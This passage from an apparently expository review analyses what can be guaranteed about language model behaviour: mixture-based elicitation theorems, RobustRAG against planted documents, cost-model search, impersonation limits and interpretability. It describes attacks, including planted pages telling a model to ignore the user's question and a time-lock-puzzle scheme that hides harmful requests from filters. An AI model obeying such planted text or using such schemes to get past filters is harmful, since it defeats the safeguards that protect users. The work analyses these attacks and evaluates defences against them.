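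They also prove, under somewhat stronger conditions, that a fixed protective prompt does not guarantee good behaviour. A system prompt can lower the starting odds of the bad part, but only by a finite factor, which a longer attack can overcome. An attacker limited to short messages can spread the attack over several turns. Generating several answers and keeping the best one doesn't guarantee safety either. If 99.9% of answers come from the bad part, then when ten are generated, all ten will come from it 99% of the time.

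They tested parts of the theory on Meta's LLaMA models. They estimated β and the variation around it, then measured how far the prompted model's output was from that of a badly behaved component. The distance shrank with longer prompts, as the theory predicts. Prompts built by the method in their proof also lowered the behaviour scores of real models. From the estimates, they could calculate roughly how long such a prompt would have to be. Models without safety training needed little prompting to behave badly. The LLaMA models are several generations old, so the measured lengths are weak evidence about current systems, but the theorem doesn't depend on a model's age.

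### An occasional slip is not a hidden persona

The paper's summary states the result for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited", but only within the limits of its framework, which exclude some ordinary failures. For example, a tutor might make a rude remark in one sentence out of a thousand, at random. Rudeness then has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more frequent, because its probability doesn't depend on the context.

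The theorem does not apply to this tutor because the tutor has no badly behaved part with a fixed positive share α. If it had such a part, and that part were rude in every sentence, the probability of n rude sentences in a row would be at least α for every n. For this tutor the probability is 0.001^n, which falls below any positive α once n is large enough. The theorem is about bad behaviour that persists once it starts, as when a model adopts the persona of a malicious character.

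For a behaviour that does persist, the theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee for the unaided model. Reducing the share to exactly zero could restore the guarantee, but sampling answers cannot confirm this, since a share of one in a billion would almost never show up. A guarantee about average behaviour is still possible if few real users write text that brings out the bad part. The theorem applies to one fixed set of weights, and retraining changes both the share and β. It does not cover checks by separate software.

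### Does a real model behave like a mixture?

Part of the mixture picture is true of any language model. Anyone can split a probability distribution over texts into two parts, and Bayes' rule then gives each part's new share after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues use this fact, so their argument doesn't require the network to perform Bayesian inference internally. It is still unknown whether some split yields parts that are few, stable and meaningful enough to predict behaviour. In the LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues found that the internal representations of positive and negative statements formed clusters that roughly matched the two parts of their split.

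Some of the experiments on personalisation fit this account well. In the study of planted personas, for example, each harmless answer may have been slightly more typical of one persona and so have raised that persona's odds.

Other results fit less well. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of conversation between a user's profile and a doubtful claim, the profile's effect on inappropriate agreement fell by at least half. Under Bayes' rule, text that is equally probable under both sources leaves their odds unchanged, however long it is, so a neutral conversation should not weaken the profile's effect. Perhaps the conversation wasn't neutral, since its subject and tone are also evidence about the user. A simpler explanation is that models make less use of distant text. In that case, an estimate of β from short prompts could badly overstate the effect of long ones, and the theorem's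 condition that β stays above a fixed level might fail.

The mixture also doesn't explain well how a model uses specific details from its context. The shares of a few broad personas can't specify that this pupil's experiment uses a 300-gram trolley. For the tutor to use that fact, either the list of sources must be enormous or something else in the model must carry it from the profile to the answer.

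### A learned algorithm instead

On the rival account, the model runs a learning algorithm over the examples. The simplest demonstrations use numbers instead of language. Each example is a pair (x, y), where y is x multiplied by a hidden number plus some noise, and the model has to predict y for a new x. *Ridge regression* is a standard way to do this. With one hidden number, its estimate is

sum of (x × y) / (sum of x² + λ),

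where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden number across tasks. The more noise there is, the closer the estimate stays to zero.

For the examples (1, 2.2) and (2, 3.8), with λ = 1, the estimate is 9.8/6, or 1.63, so the prediction for x = 3 is 4.9. With λ = 0, the prediction would be 5.9. Researchers have proved that if a very simple transformer, with one layer and a linear version of attention, reaches the best possible weights when trained on such problems, it carries out one step of gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate by small corrections. This only approximates ridge regression, because the fixed weights can't divide by a sum that changes with the examples. But the network still calculates an estimate from the examples instead of looking up the hidden number in a list of known tasks, and it would do this even for a number that never occurred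 in training.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. If the hidden numbers follow a bell curve around zero, the ridge estimate is also the average that Bayes' rule gives after the examples. Both methods then give 4.9, so predictions alone don't show whether a network weighs possible tasks or performs ridge regression. The accounts differ on tasks unlike anything in training, where the mixture theorems give no guarantee but an algorithm might still work.

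Wies and colleagues object that the evidence for the algorithm mostly shows what a transformer could do. Several proofs show that attention can carry out gradient descent on examples in the context, but not that training on natural text produces weights that do this. Jiao and colleagues add that researchers usually train these networks on sequences of worked problems designed to teach in-context learning, whereas real training text has no such structure. Many of the proofs also replace the softmax in attention with something simpler, or cover only very shallow networks.

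The broadest result of this kind has the same weakness. In 2024, Petrov and colleagues proved that one fixed transformer can be prompted to approximate any continuous function, but they constructed its weights by hand. The proof therefore doesn't show that a commercial model can be prompted to approximate any such function. If it could, guarantees would be harder to give, because the functions a prompt could select would include every harmful one.

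### Error bounds larger than one

Theorems from 2026 develop both accounts but don't show which one describes real models. Jiao and colleagues start from a mixture of tasks and give a formula for the error of a prompted model. They define a question's ambiguity, A, as the probability that the user meant a task other than the most probable one. For example, "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise", depending on whether the task is to name a nationality, a profession or a quality. Without examples in the prompt, the gap between the model's probability for an answer and that answer's probability under the most probable task is at most A plus the error left over from training.

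With m examples, the bound becomes

training error + r × φ + (e^(2nφ) × c × ε)^m × A.

Here r is the length of the answer and n is the maximum length of the whole text. The symbol c now stands for the largest ratio between the shares of any two tasks, and ε grows with the ambiguity of the examples. The symbol φ limits how much the text before a separator can change the logarithm of the next token's probability. If the expression in brackets is below 1, the last term shrinks exponentially as the user adds examples.

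Suppose the question is 50% ambiguous, each example is 1% ambiguous, no task is more than ten times as common as another, and φ is zero. The expression in brackets is then about 0.2, and three examples reduce the last term from 50% to 0.4%. If the examples are 10% ambiguous instead, the expression is 2.2 and the bound gets worse with each example. The theorem then no longer shows that the examples help, though they still might.

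Jiao and colleagues state the condition for success as ε < 1/c, which omits the factor e^(2nφ). With texts of 1,000 tokens and φ = 0.001, this factor is about 7.4. It raises the expression in the favourable case from 0.2 to 1.5, so with an influence of just a tenth of a percent per token, the bound no longer guarantees success.

The training error is a far bigger problem. It grows with the vocabulary size raised to the power n + 2. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of only 100 tokens, that is about 10^479, and the theorem divides it by only the fourth root of the number of training tokens. Ignoring constants, bringing this term below 1 would take more than 10^1917 training tokens. Since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, the bound rules nothing out for any real model. The proof also uses a single-layer network wide enough to memorise the right probabilities for every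 possible text.

The part about examples could still be informative with a better bound on the training error. But it assumes that all the examples and the question share one task, and that each example points to that task as the most probable. A carefully written set of examples might meet these assumptions, but a pupil's chat history would not, because it mixes homework with jokes and complaints.

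Jiao and colleagues also analyse chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include the reasoning steps. If every wrong line of reasoning differs from the right one in more than K steps, the exponent m becomes m × K, so each example removes more of the ambiguity. This result includes the same training error.

### Are bigger models more robust?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, work with the learned algorithm. They ask what happens when somebody shifts the tasks away from those the model expects, by up to a distance ρ. They take a one-layer transformer with linear attention, treat it as performing exact ridge regression, and bound its worst average error by the normal value plus

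C × ρ × √(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N),

and a remainder of order 1/N. In this formula d is the number of hidden values in a task, m is the size of each attention component, N is the number of examples, and C is a constant. They conclude that the largest safe shift grows in proportion to √m, so a model four times as large in this respect tolerates twice the shift.

The proof starts from exact ridge regression, although the earlier work behind it established only one step of gradient descent for such a network. It also assumes the relationship with m instead of deriving it from the way the network computes. The lemma that is supposed to supply the factor √(d/m) contains no m, and the factor enters later through "linear multi-head scaling assumptions". Zhang and colleagues report that they verified the key derivations with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but such a check doesn't show whether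 an assumption is true of a network.

Under the formula, the certified shift also can't grow without limit as m increases, because the second term doesn't depend on the model's size. If the tolerable extra error is 0.1 and the context has 16 examples, that term alone keeps the certified shift below 0.9.

They then tested 21 real models, with up to 7 billion weights, by flipping some of the labels in the examples. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which a model still got more than 70% of answers right. With eight examples, this share was 44%, 51% and 59% for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. With four examples, however, the 3-billion-weight model reached 60% and the 7-billion-weight model only 57%. Among the Cerebras models, one with 590 million weights tolerated 30% and one with 1.3 billion only 20%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller Qwen model's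 better result to its greater number of layers, but the larger Cerebras model did worse than the smaller one despite having twice as many layers.

Several of the reported shares of flipped labels are above 50%, although the experiment is described as flipping at most half. If those shares are right, the results count against the theory. A method that fits the labels, as ridge regression does, should give reversed answers once most of the labels are wrong. A model that stays above 70% accuracy must be relying on what it already knew about the task, as Wies and colleagues would predict. Zhang and colleagues noticed this kind of "pseudo-robustness" themselves in a control task on film-review sentiment. They present the tests on real models as qualitative evidence and say that extending the theory to ordinary attention remains an open problem.

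### When the examples settle the answer

A more basic question is whether the context contains enough information for anyone to answer correctly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) answers it exactly for a family of small arithmetic problems. In each problem, a hidden rule multiplies each number in a list by a secret whole number, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by a prime such as 5.

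Suppose the lists have two numbers and the prime is 5. If the answer for (1, 0) is 3, the answer for (2, 0) must be 1, because doubling 3 gives 6, which leaves a remainder of 1. The answer for (0, 1) could still be anything from 0 to 4. In general, the examples determine the answer exactly when the question can be built by multiplying the examples by whole numbers, adding the results and taking remainders. The multipliers are a *certificate* that anyone can check without knowing the secret numbers. If no such multipliers exist, two rules that fit all the examples but give different answers to the question prove that its answer is still open.

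A simple formula gives the chance that random examples settle every possible question. With lists of four numbers and the prime 5, three examples never suffice, four suffice 76% of the time, five 95% and six 99%. Finding the smallest set of examples that forces a given answer is much harder. Alpay and Alakkad prove that this problem is NP-complete for general finite families of rules, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

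They also analyse what happens when someone adds text to a prompt. In their framework, a prompt selects the interpretations that fit it best, and a conclusion holds if it is true in all of them. Adding text preserves every earlier conclusion exactly when the longer prompt selects only interpretations that the shorter one also selected. "Explain this to a twelve-year-old" may select only interpretations that avoid vectors, but adding "she won the national physics olympiad" could select some that include them. A guarantee about the shorter prompt therefore doesn't automatically apply to the longer one.

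None of this describes how a language model works. Alpay and Alakkad call their approach "intentionally semantic rather than mechanistic" and claim no knowledge of circuits or activations. They asked nine small and medium-sized models to write certificates for 12 of the arithmetic problems. The best, Qwen3 14B, got all 12 right and the worst got one. They left out the strongest models, which they say solve the whole set. But a model that can write a certificate when asked may still answer ordinary questions some other way, and they don't treat the experiment as evidence for the theorems.

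Their reasoning about open answers doesn't depend on knowing anything about the model, and it applies beyond arithmetic. Suppose two pupils have identical profiles and ask the tutor the same question, but any answer that suits one would fail the other. The tutor receives the same text from both, so it is equally likely to give any particular answer to either pupil. The probability that an answer suits the first pupil and the probability that it suits the second can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them will get an unsuitable answer at least half the time.

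## What can be guaranteed by software placed around the model?

A language model tutor that receives identical text from two pupils can't treat them differently, whatever its weights are. This limits how well it can adapt, but a developer can also use it to protect pupils. If the surrounding software never sends a pupil's medical record to the model, the record can't affect the answer. The developer can prove this without understanding the model, because the proof is about the software, which is an ordinary program that people can read.

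Developers can guarantee other properties in a similar way, by controlling what enters the model, which tokens it can output, or how several answers are combined. These guarantees are strongest for properties that a simple program can check, and much weaker for harm, meaning and the user's intentions.

### Information the model never receives

Withholding a fact from the model guarantees that it can't affect the answer, even if an attacker writes the question or somebody has sabotaged the model. But the developer has to keep the fact from reaching the model another way. It must not be in the training data, and if the model can search the school's database, the software must block searches of medical records. Telling the model in the system prompt not to look at them isn't enough, because it might not obey.

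The rest of the context may also give the fact away. Suppose 3% of pupils have diabetes, and a remark about needing a snack at eleven o'clock is 20 times as common among them as among other pupils. If the software deletes the diagnosis but leaves the remark in, the remark raises the probability of diabetes from 3% to 38%, by Bayes' rule. The software guarantees only that the answer can't reveal more about the withheld fact than the text the model receives. Deleting the remark as well would protect the pupil's privacy better, but each deletion leaves the tutor with less to adapt to. For example, a tutor that isn't told about the diabetes might suggest an experiment with sugary drinks.

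### Form without meaning

Software that controls the choice of tokens can guarantee the form of an answer. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, the developer writes a grammar, a set of rules for well-formed answers. Before drawing each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that can't lead to a well-formed answer and scales up the rest. Every finished answer then obeys the grammar, whatever the context. The software must also ensure that the answer can finish within the length limit, because an answer that is cut off may break the grammar.

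The tutor's word list is a rule of this kind, so a developer can give a worst-case guarantee that every answer stays on the list. This doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct, because a false explanation of force may also use only listed words.

The constraint can also make answers misleading. Suppose the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", and the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 90%, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%. After rescaling, the software returns "yes" 60% of the time, and the user can't tell that the model would probably have answered "I don't know" without the constraint.

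Blocking one token at a time causes a less obvious distortion. Suppose 90% of a model's answers start with A and 10% with B, but only 1% of the answers that start with A are well formed, while all of those that start with B are. If the software discarded malformed answers and tried again, about 8% of the accepted answers would start with A. With token-by-token blocking, 90% of them do, because A is still an allowed first token. Those answers are then forced into continuations that together had only a 1% probability under the model.

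### Answering from each document separately

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved documents to the model's context, which lets strangers influence the answer. Someone can plant a web page that contains a false fact or an instruction to ignore the user's question. If software puts that page into one context with nine others, it can change the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. In the simplest version, the model answers the question ten times, each time from only one of the pages, and the software combines the ten answers.

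For a multiple-choice question, the software can take a vote. Suppose the result is 8 to 2. Each document affects only one vote, so someone who alters two documents can move at most two votes from the winner to the runner-up, and the winner still leads 6 to 4 at worst. Altering three documents could produce a tie. In general, the answer can't change if the winner's lead is greater than twice the number of altered documents. This requires the unaltered documents to produce the same votes as before, so the software has to pick the most probable token each time instead of drawing at random.

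This proof holds regardless of how the model reads a document. An attacker can write infinitely many different pages, but the software lets each page change only one vote, so the number of cases to check is small.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". Xiang and colleagues extract the keywords from each answer, count each keyword at most once per answer, and keep the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from the question and these keywords, without seeing the documents.

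Suppose a keyword needs three votes to be kept, and an attacker adds one document. Keywords with three or more votes from the genuine documents will be kept whatever the attacker does, and those with one or none will be left out. The attacker can only affect keywords with exactly two. If there are four of these, 16 sets of keywords are possible, so the developer can run the model on all 16 and check the worst answer. If there are more than 15 undecided keywords, Xiang and colleagues certify nothing.

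For longer texts, they add up the next-token probabilities from the separate documents instead. One document can add at most 1 to any token's total, so a token with a large enough lead is chosen whatever that document contains.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and 38% had a certified correct answer. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certified answers. Two known attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against ordinary retrieval succeeded about 10% of the time against RobustRAG. Most of the tests allowed one malicious document among ten. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, and newer ones would probably answer more accurately from a single document.

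An answer can be certified as stable and still be wrong. If eight of the ten pages copied the same mistake from one another, the mistake wins the vote 8 to 2. The method also can't answer a question that requires facts from two pages, unless the software happens to put them in the same group. Larger groups make this more likely but leave fewer votes, and with all ten pages in one group, a single planted page can again control the answer.

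A deeper problem for personalisation is that preventing any single document from changing the answer also prevents one from improving it. A pupil's nut allergy may appear in only one of ten stored memories, and in a vote on what to cook, the other nine would outvote it.

### Limiting what one example reveals

Voting can also protect privacy. Suppose a school puts marked essays into the tutor's context as examples, and wants the tutor's answers to reveal nothing about any one pupil's essay. *Differential privacy* makes this goal precise. A procedure has differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if replacing any one example changes the probability of any set of possible results by a factor of at most e^ε. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1.

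In one form of private in-context learning, the software divides the examples into separate groups, asks the model the same question with each group, and counts the answers. It doesn't simply return the winner. It draws an answer at random from a fixed list, with probabilities proportional to

e^(ε × votes / 2).

Each example belongs to only one group, so replacing it changes each answer's count by at most one. This changes the expression for any answer, and the sum of the expressions, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each answer's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε. As with RobustRAG, the proof does not depend on how the model works internally.

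The random draw costs accuracy. This table shows how often the software returns the more popular of two possible answers.

| Votes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| 8 to 2 | 57% | 82% | 95% |
| 80 to 20 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten groups and ε = 0.1, the result is not much better than a coin toss. Using a hundred groups solves this, but requires more examples and a hundred runs of the model for each question.

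The privacy loss also adds up over repeated answers. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular essay contains a confession. One answer at ε = 0.1 can raise this to at most 52.5%. After 90 answers, the total ε is 9, and the limit is 99.99%. More careful accounting reduces the total to about 6 if the school accepts a one-in-a-million exception to the guarantee, but that still allows 99.7%. One remedy is to use the private procedure once to write artificial examples, which the tutor can reuse for any number of questions without further loss of privacy, though they may be worse than the originals.

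Differential privacy works well for protecting examples that come from other people, but applying it to the user's own profile would prevent most of the adaptation. If a pupil has a 20% chance of getting a suitable answer without her profile, using the profile can raise that chance to at most 54% at ε = 1 and 22% at ε = 0.1.

### "Almost surely safe", according to a cost model

Some software tries to control harm by searching among the answers a model could give. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each answer a safety budget. A *cost model*, a separate network trained to score harm, gives each token a harm score of zero or more. The software looks for the most helpful answer whose total score stays within the budget. "Almost surely" in the title is the mathematical term for "with probability one".

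Ji and colleagues enforce the budget by making each choice of token also depend on how much of the budget remains. The penalty is infinite once the budget runs out. A rule for choosing tokens that overspent even once in a billion answers would therefore have an infinite average penalty. So if the best rule has a finite average penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one.

This proof is correct, but its assumption of a finite penalty includes much of the conclusion, because that assumption holds only if some rule can always stay within the budget. The working system, InferenceGuard, samples several continuations, keeps the ones with the best scores and repeats, instead of calculating the best rule. It uses a large finite penalty and a small network that predicts whether an unfinished answer will exceed the budget. In tests, the share of answers that stayed within the budget was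 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training.

A developer could reach 100% for both models more easily by checking each finished answer and substituting a refusal for any that exceeds the budget. Keeping the answers useful is the hard part. One of the rival methods in the experiment often stayed within the budget by producing very short answers.

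Even a perfect score would guarantee only that the answers are safe according to the cost model, which both guided the search and graded the results. If the cost model assigns a low cost to dangerous medical advice, that advice counts as safe. Searching through many answers may make such mistakes more common, because the search favors answers that look helpful and have a low cost, including harmful ones whose cost is wrongly low. Ji and colleagues leave the study of deliberate attempts to get around the safety measures to future work.

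Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a softer constraint. They want the most helpful answers for which the average cost, over all questions and answers, is at most some limit. Their method, LARA, finds a price λ for each unit of cost and scores every answer as

helpfulness − λ × cost.

In their experiment with a small Llama model, λ was 0.6. An answer with helpfulness 3 and cost 2 then scores 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8 and loses to an answer with helpfulness 2 and cost 0, which scores 2. If λ were 0, the first answer would win. In their theory, raising λ never increases the average cost, so the software can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

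The theory covers a sampler that draws whole answers, weighting the model's original probability for each by e^(score/β), where β controls how far answers may depart from the model's usual ones. Choosing the best of several complete answers approximates this. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic that doesn't guarantee the limit when the software steers token by token. They also prove a bound on the error from estimating λ, but it is too loose to use. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, λ lies between 0 and 2, and β is 1, the bound requires more than six billion sampled answers to each calibration question.

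Like the guarantees from calibration, this one concerns an average. Its additional weakness is that very harmless answers can offset harmful ones, because costs can be negative. If 95% of answers have a cost of −0.5 and the other 5% have a cost of 5, the average is below zero.

The two automated judges in the experiment gave different results on whether the method made answers safer. According to a cost model, choosing the best of several answers with no penalty for harm produced very harmful responses, and λ = 0.6 gave the best balance of any method that left the weights unchanged. GPT-4o-mini rated the same method's answers about equally harmless at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues found that its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised models), and they recommend trusting the specialised models. They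 may be right, but a comparison with people's ratings would be better evidence. If those ratings matched GPT-4o-mini's, the method would meet its limit without noticeably reducing harm.

### Rewriting dangerous prompts

Developers could also act on the prompt before the model reads it, rather than on the model's answers. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues about persistent bad behaviour doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the model without added software.

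Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider software that rewrites prompts. Each prompt has a harm score, which measures how badly the model would behave in response, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. They prove that no rewriter can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to a prompt causes only a small change in the rewritten version.
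- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

To see why, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's position is its harm score, and the threshold is 0.5. The rewriter leaves safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, so its output there is not below the threshold. The same argument works in any space of prompts that is in one piece and has both safe and unsafe regions, if the harm score is also continuous.

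Real text doesn't form such a space, because no series of tiny steps leads from the word "twelve" to the word "thirteen". Software needn't be continuous either. A filter that replaces every dangerous message with "Please ask me about physics" makes an abrupt jump, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, but this implies only that a complete defence must turn two different prompts into the same one, which the filter is designed to do.

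Where the theorem does apply, the failure may be slight. The prompt that gets through has a harm score exactly at the threshold, so a developer can set the threshold low enough that such a prompt is harmless. Under a stronger theorem, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but this theorem applies only if the harm score rises steeply in some direction compared with how much the rewriter can reduce it.

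The experiments don't show that this is common. Bhatt and colleagues sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into squares on a grid, of which 66 were unsafe. In the main test, the defence left every prompt unchanged, so the same 66 were certain to stay unsafe. They also built a rewriter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer, and the three squares that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did so. But a discontinuous rewriter, which could jump up to eight squares, left no unsafe squares. For GPT-5 Mini, they found no unsafe prompts by the same threshold, so the theorem did not apply.

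### Harmful requests that a filter can't recognise

Replacing dangerous messages works only if the software can recognise them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that recognising them can be impossible in practice for a filter that runs much faster than the model. Developers usually want a fast filter, because one as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking.

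The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. If n is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and calculate 2^4 = 16. When n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, so everyone except the puzzle's maker has to do all the squarings one after another.

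An attacker can use the puzzle to get a request past the filter.

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent physics questions makes random choices, such as "ball" or "trolley". The attacker uses the digits to make these choices.
3. The result is an ordinary physics question. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish it from an innocent one.
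4. The model works out the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The theorem shows that such a model could exist. Ball and colleagues admit that their own construction is contrived, since an ordinary model doesn't look for encrypted instructions in the choice between "ball" and "trolley". But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when an attacker used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Like Srivastava's result about trapdoors, the theorem matters most to a buyer who suspects that the supplier has sabotaged the model.

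They also consider a filter that can change a prompt instead of only blocking it. Rewording the physics question might destroy the hidden digits. But if text can be watermarked so that the watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to hide requests that survive those edits.

The result for filters that check the model's answers is stronger in one respect, because even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. But this proof relies on an answer whose harm is hidden in a puzzle that would take far too long to solve, and it assumes that the harm occurs anyway. A business plan whose bad effects nobody can foresee might fit that description. The proof doesn't apply to faults that are easy to detect, such as a word that isn't on the tutor's list.

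Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no method of building fast filters works for every possible model while still letting a wide variety of innocent prompts through. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. A developer can avoid the problem by allowing only a limited set of prompts. If pupils can only choose from 500 approved questions, the filter just has to check whether the question is on the list.

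### False claims about who is asking

Even a filter that recognises a request perfectly may not be able to predict what the user will do with the answer. Suppose a teacher asks the tutor for the answers to tomorrow's test, and a pupil sends the same message, claiming to be the teacher. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) calculates the least help the pupil can get if the tutor is to remain useful to the teacher.

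Suppose the tutor can give four answers, with these invented values to each of them.

| Answer | Value to the teacher | Value to the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0 | 0 |
| General advice on marking | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A worked solution to a similar question | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The full answer key | 1 | 0.95 |

The school wants the teacher to get an average value of at least 0.5. The tutor can choose among the answers at random, and it does best by giving the advice two-thirds of the time and the worked solution one-third of the time. The teacher's average is then 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the pupil's is 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.3, or about 0.167. Every other mixture that meets the target gives the pupil more. For example, handing over the full key half the time and refusing otherwise gives the pupil 0.475. If the school raises its target to 0.9, the pupil gets at least 0.73.

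The theorem shows that asking questions first, such as which class the teacher has on Tuesdays, doesn't help the tutor if the pupil can reply just as the teacher would. Whatever rule the tutor follows, a pupil who copies the teacher's messages gets the same mixture of answers as the teacher, so if the teacher's average is at least 0.5, the pupil's is at least 0.167. The proof doesn't depend on how the tutor processes the messages, so a more intelligent model or filter would face the same limit.

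The result requires the pupil to be able to copy the evidence. If the imitation is imperfect, the minimum falls by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of messages (the largest difference in the probability of any event). At a distance of 0.1, the pupil still gets at least 0.067. This minimum is for the worst case, and the questions may stop most pupils because many won't imitate a teacher well.

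The minimum is above zero only if every answer that has some value to an honest user also has some value to a dishonest one. Developers can reduce the minimum by finding better answers. For example, a response worth 0.5 to the teacher but only 0.05 to the pupil would cut it from 0.167 to 0.05. The theorem has little relevance when nobody gains from lying, as with most requests for simpler language.

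Repeated attempts make the problem worse. The total help over several conversations is at least the sum of the separate minimums, even if the tutor remembers the earlier conversations. An attacker who needs to succeed only once has at least a 65% chance of doing so in ten attempts if each attempt has at least a 10% chance of success.

### What verified credentials change

The limit changes if the tutor receives something the pupil can't copy, such as a login that the school gives only to teachers. Suppose every teacher has a login, and so do 5% of dishonest users because somebody shared a password. The tutor can refuse everyone without a login and give everyone else the same mixture of answers as before. Teachers still get an average of 0.5, but the average for dishonest users falls from 0.167 to about 0.008.

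The school can guarantee zero help to cheats only if they cannot obtain the credential. If 80% of teachers have such a credential, the tutor can give them the full key and refuse everyone else. The average value over all teachers is then 0.8, the most the school can achieve with this guarantee.

Even a modest limit on help requires a credential with some predictive power. If the target is 0.5 for teachers and the limit is 0.05 for pupils who can copy everything except the credential, the credential must distinguish honest from dishonest use with at least 56% accuracy when both are equally common, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even that accuracy may not be sufficient.

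Some companies already use credentials for risky subjects. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* reports that OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work checks users' identities, roles and account security, and keeps its other safeguards in place. Such checks require people to give up some privacy, and honest users without the right credentials get less help. A credential also proves only who somebody is or what role they have. A real teacher can log in, obtain the answer key and give it to her own child, so credentials should be judged by how well they predict what people do with the answers.

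## What is known about how context acts inside the model?

Someone who has a model's weights can record its activations as it processes a prompt, change some of them partway through the calculation, and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments might show how "twelve years old" in a profile leads the model to use "push" instead of "vector", and whether the same thing would happen with a profile that nobody has tested. Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 15 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

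### What looking inside a model can prove

In a transformer, every token has its own list of activations, called the *residual stream*, which each layer uses and adds to. A probe, the kind of small classifier in Srivastava's theorem, predicts a fact from these activations. If a probe can tell a pupil's age, the activations contain information about age, but the model may not use that information.

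The information may also be obvious from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the whole input. The probe's share of the gap is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe explains 60% of the variation in pupils' ages. If word counts alone explain 58% and the ceiling is 90%, the probe has recovered only 2 of the 32 points available beyond word counts, or 6%. If word counts explain nothing and the ceiling is 70%, the probe has recovered 60 of the 70 points available, or 86%.

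To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. One method, *ablation*, switches off a component, for example by setting its output to zero. If the answer changes, the component mattered for that input, although switching it off may also have put the rest of the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. If the answer stays the same, the component may still matter. For example, when two attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) both pass on the pupil's age and the model needs only one, switching off either one alone has no effect.

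*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the tutor continues "A force is a" with "push" if the pupil's age in the profile is twelve, and with "vector" if the age is forty. A researcher copies the activations for the age in layer 10 from the run with "twelve" into the run with "forty". If "push" becomes more probable, the difference between those activations affects the answer. This locates an effect for one pair of prompts, but it doesn't show what the later layers do, or whether the model processes the age in the same way when the profile is longer.

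### Copying names and recognising tasks

Researchers explained early on how a model can repeat a name that wasn't in its training data. Suppose a profile mentions Ottoline, and the model splits her name into the tokens "Ott" and "oline". At "oline", an attention head in an early layer records that the previous token was "Ott". When "Ott" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an *induction head*, attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "oline" as the next token. Induction heads can copy specific details from a profile into an answer, which a mixture of a few broad personas can't do.

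In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form during a short stretch of training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. They suggested that these heads might account for most in-context learning. Ablation experiments supported this in very small models, but for larger ones the evidence was mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

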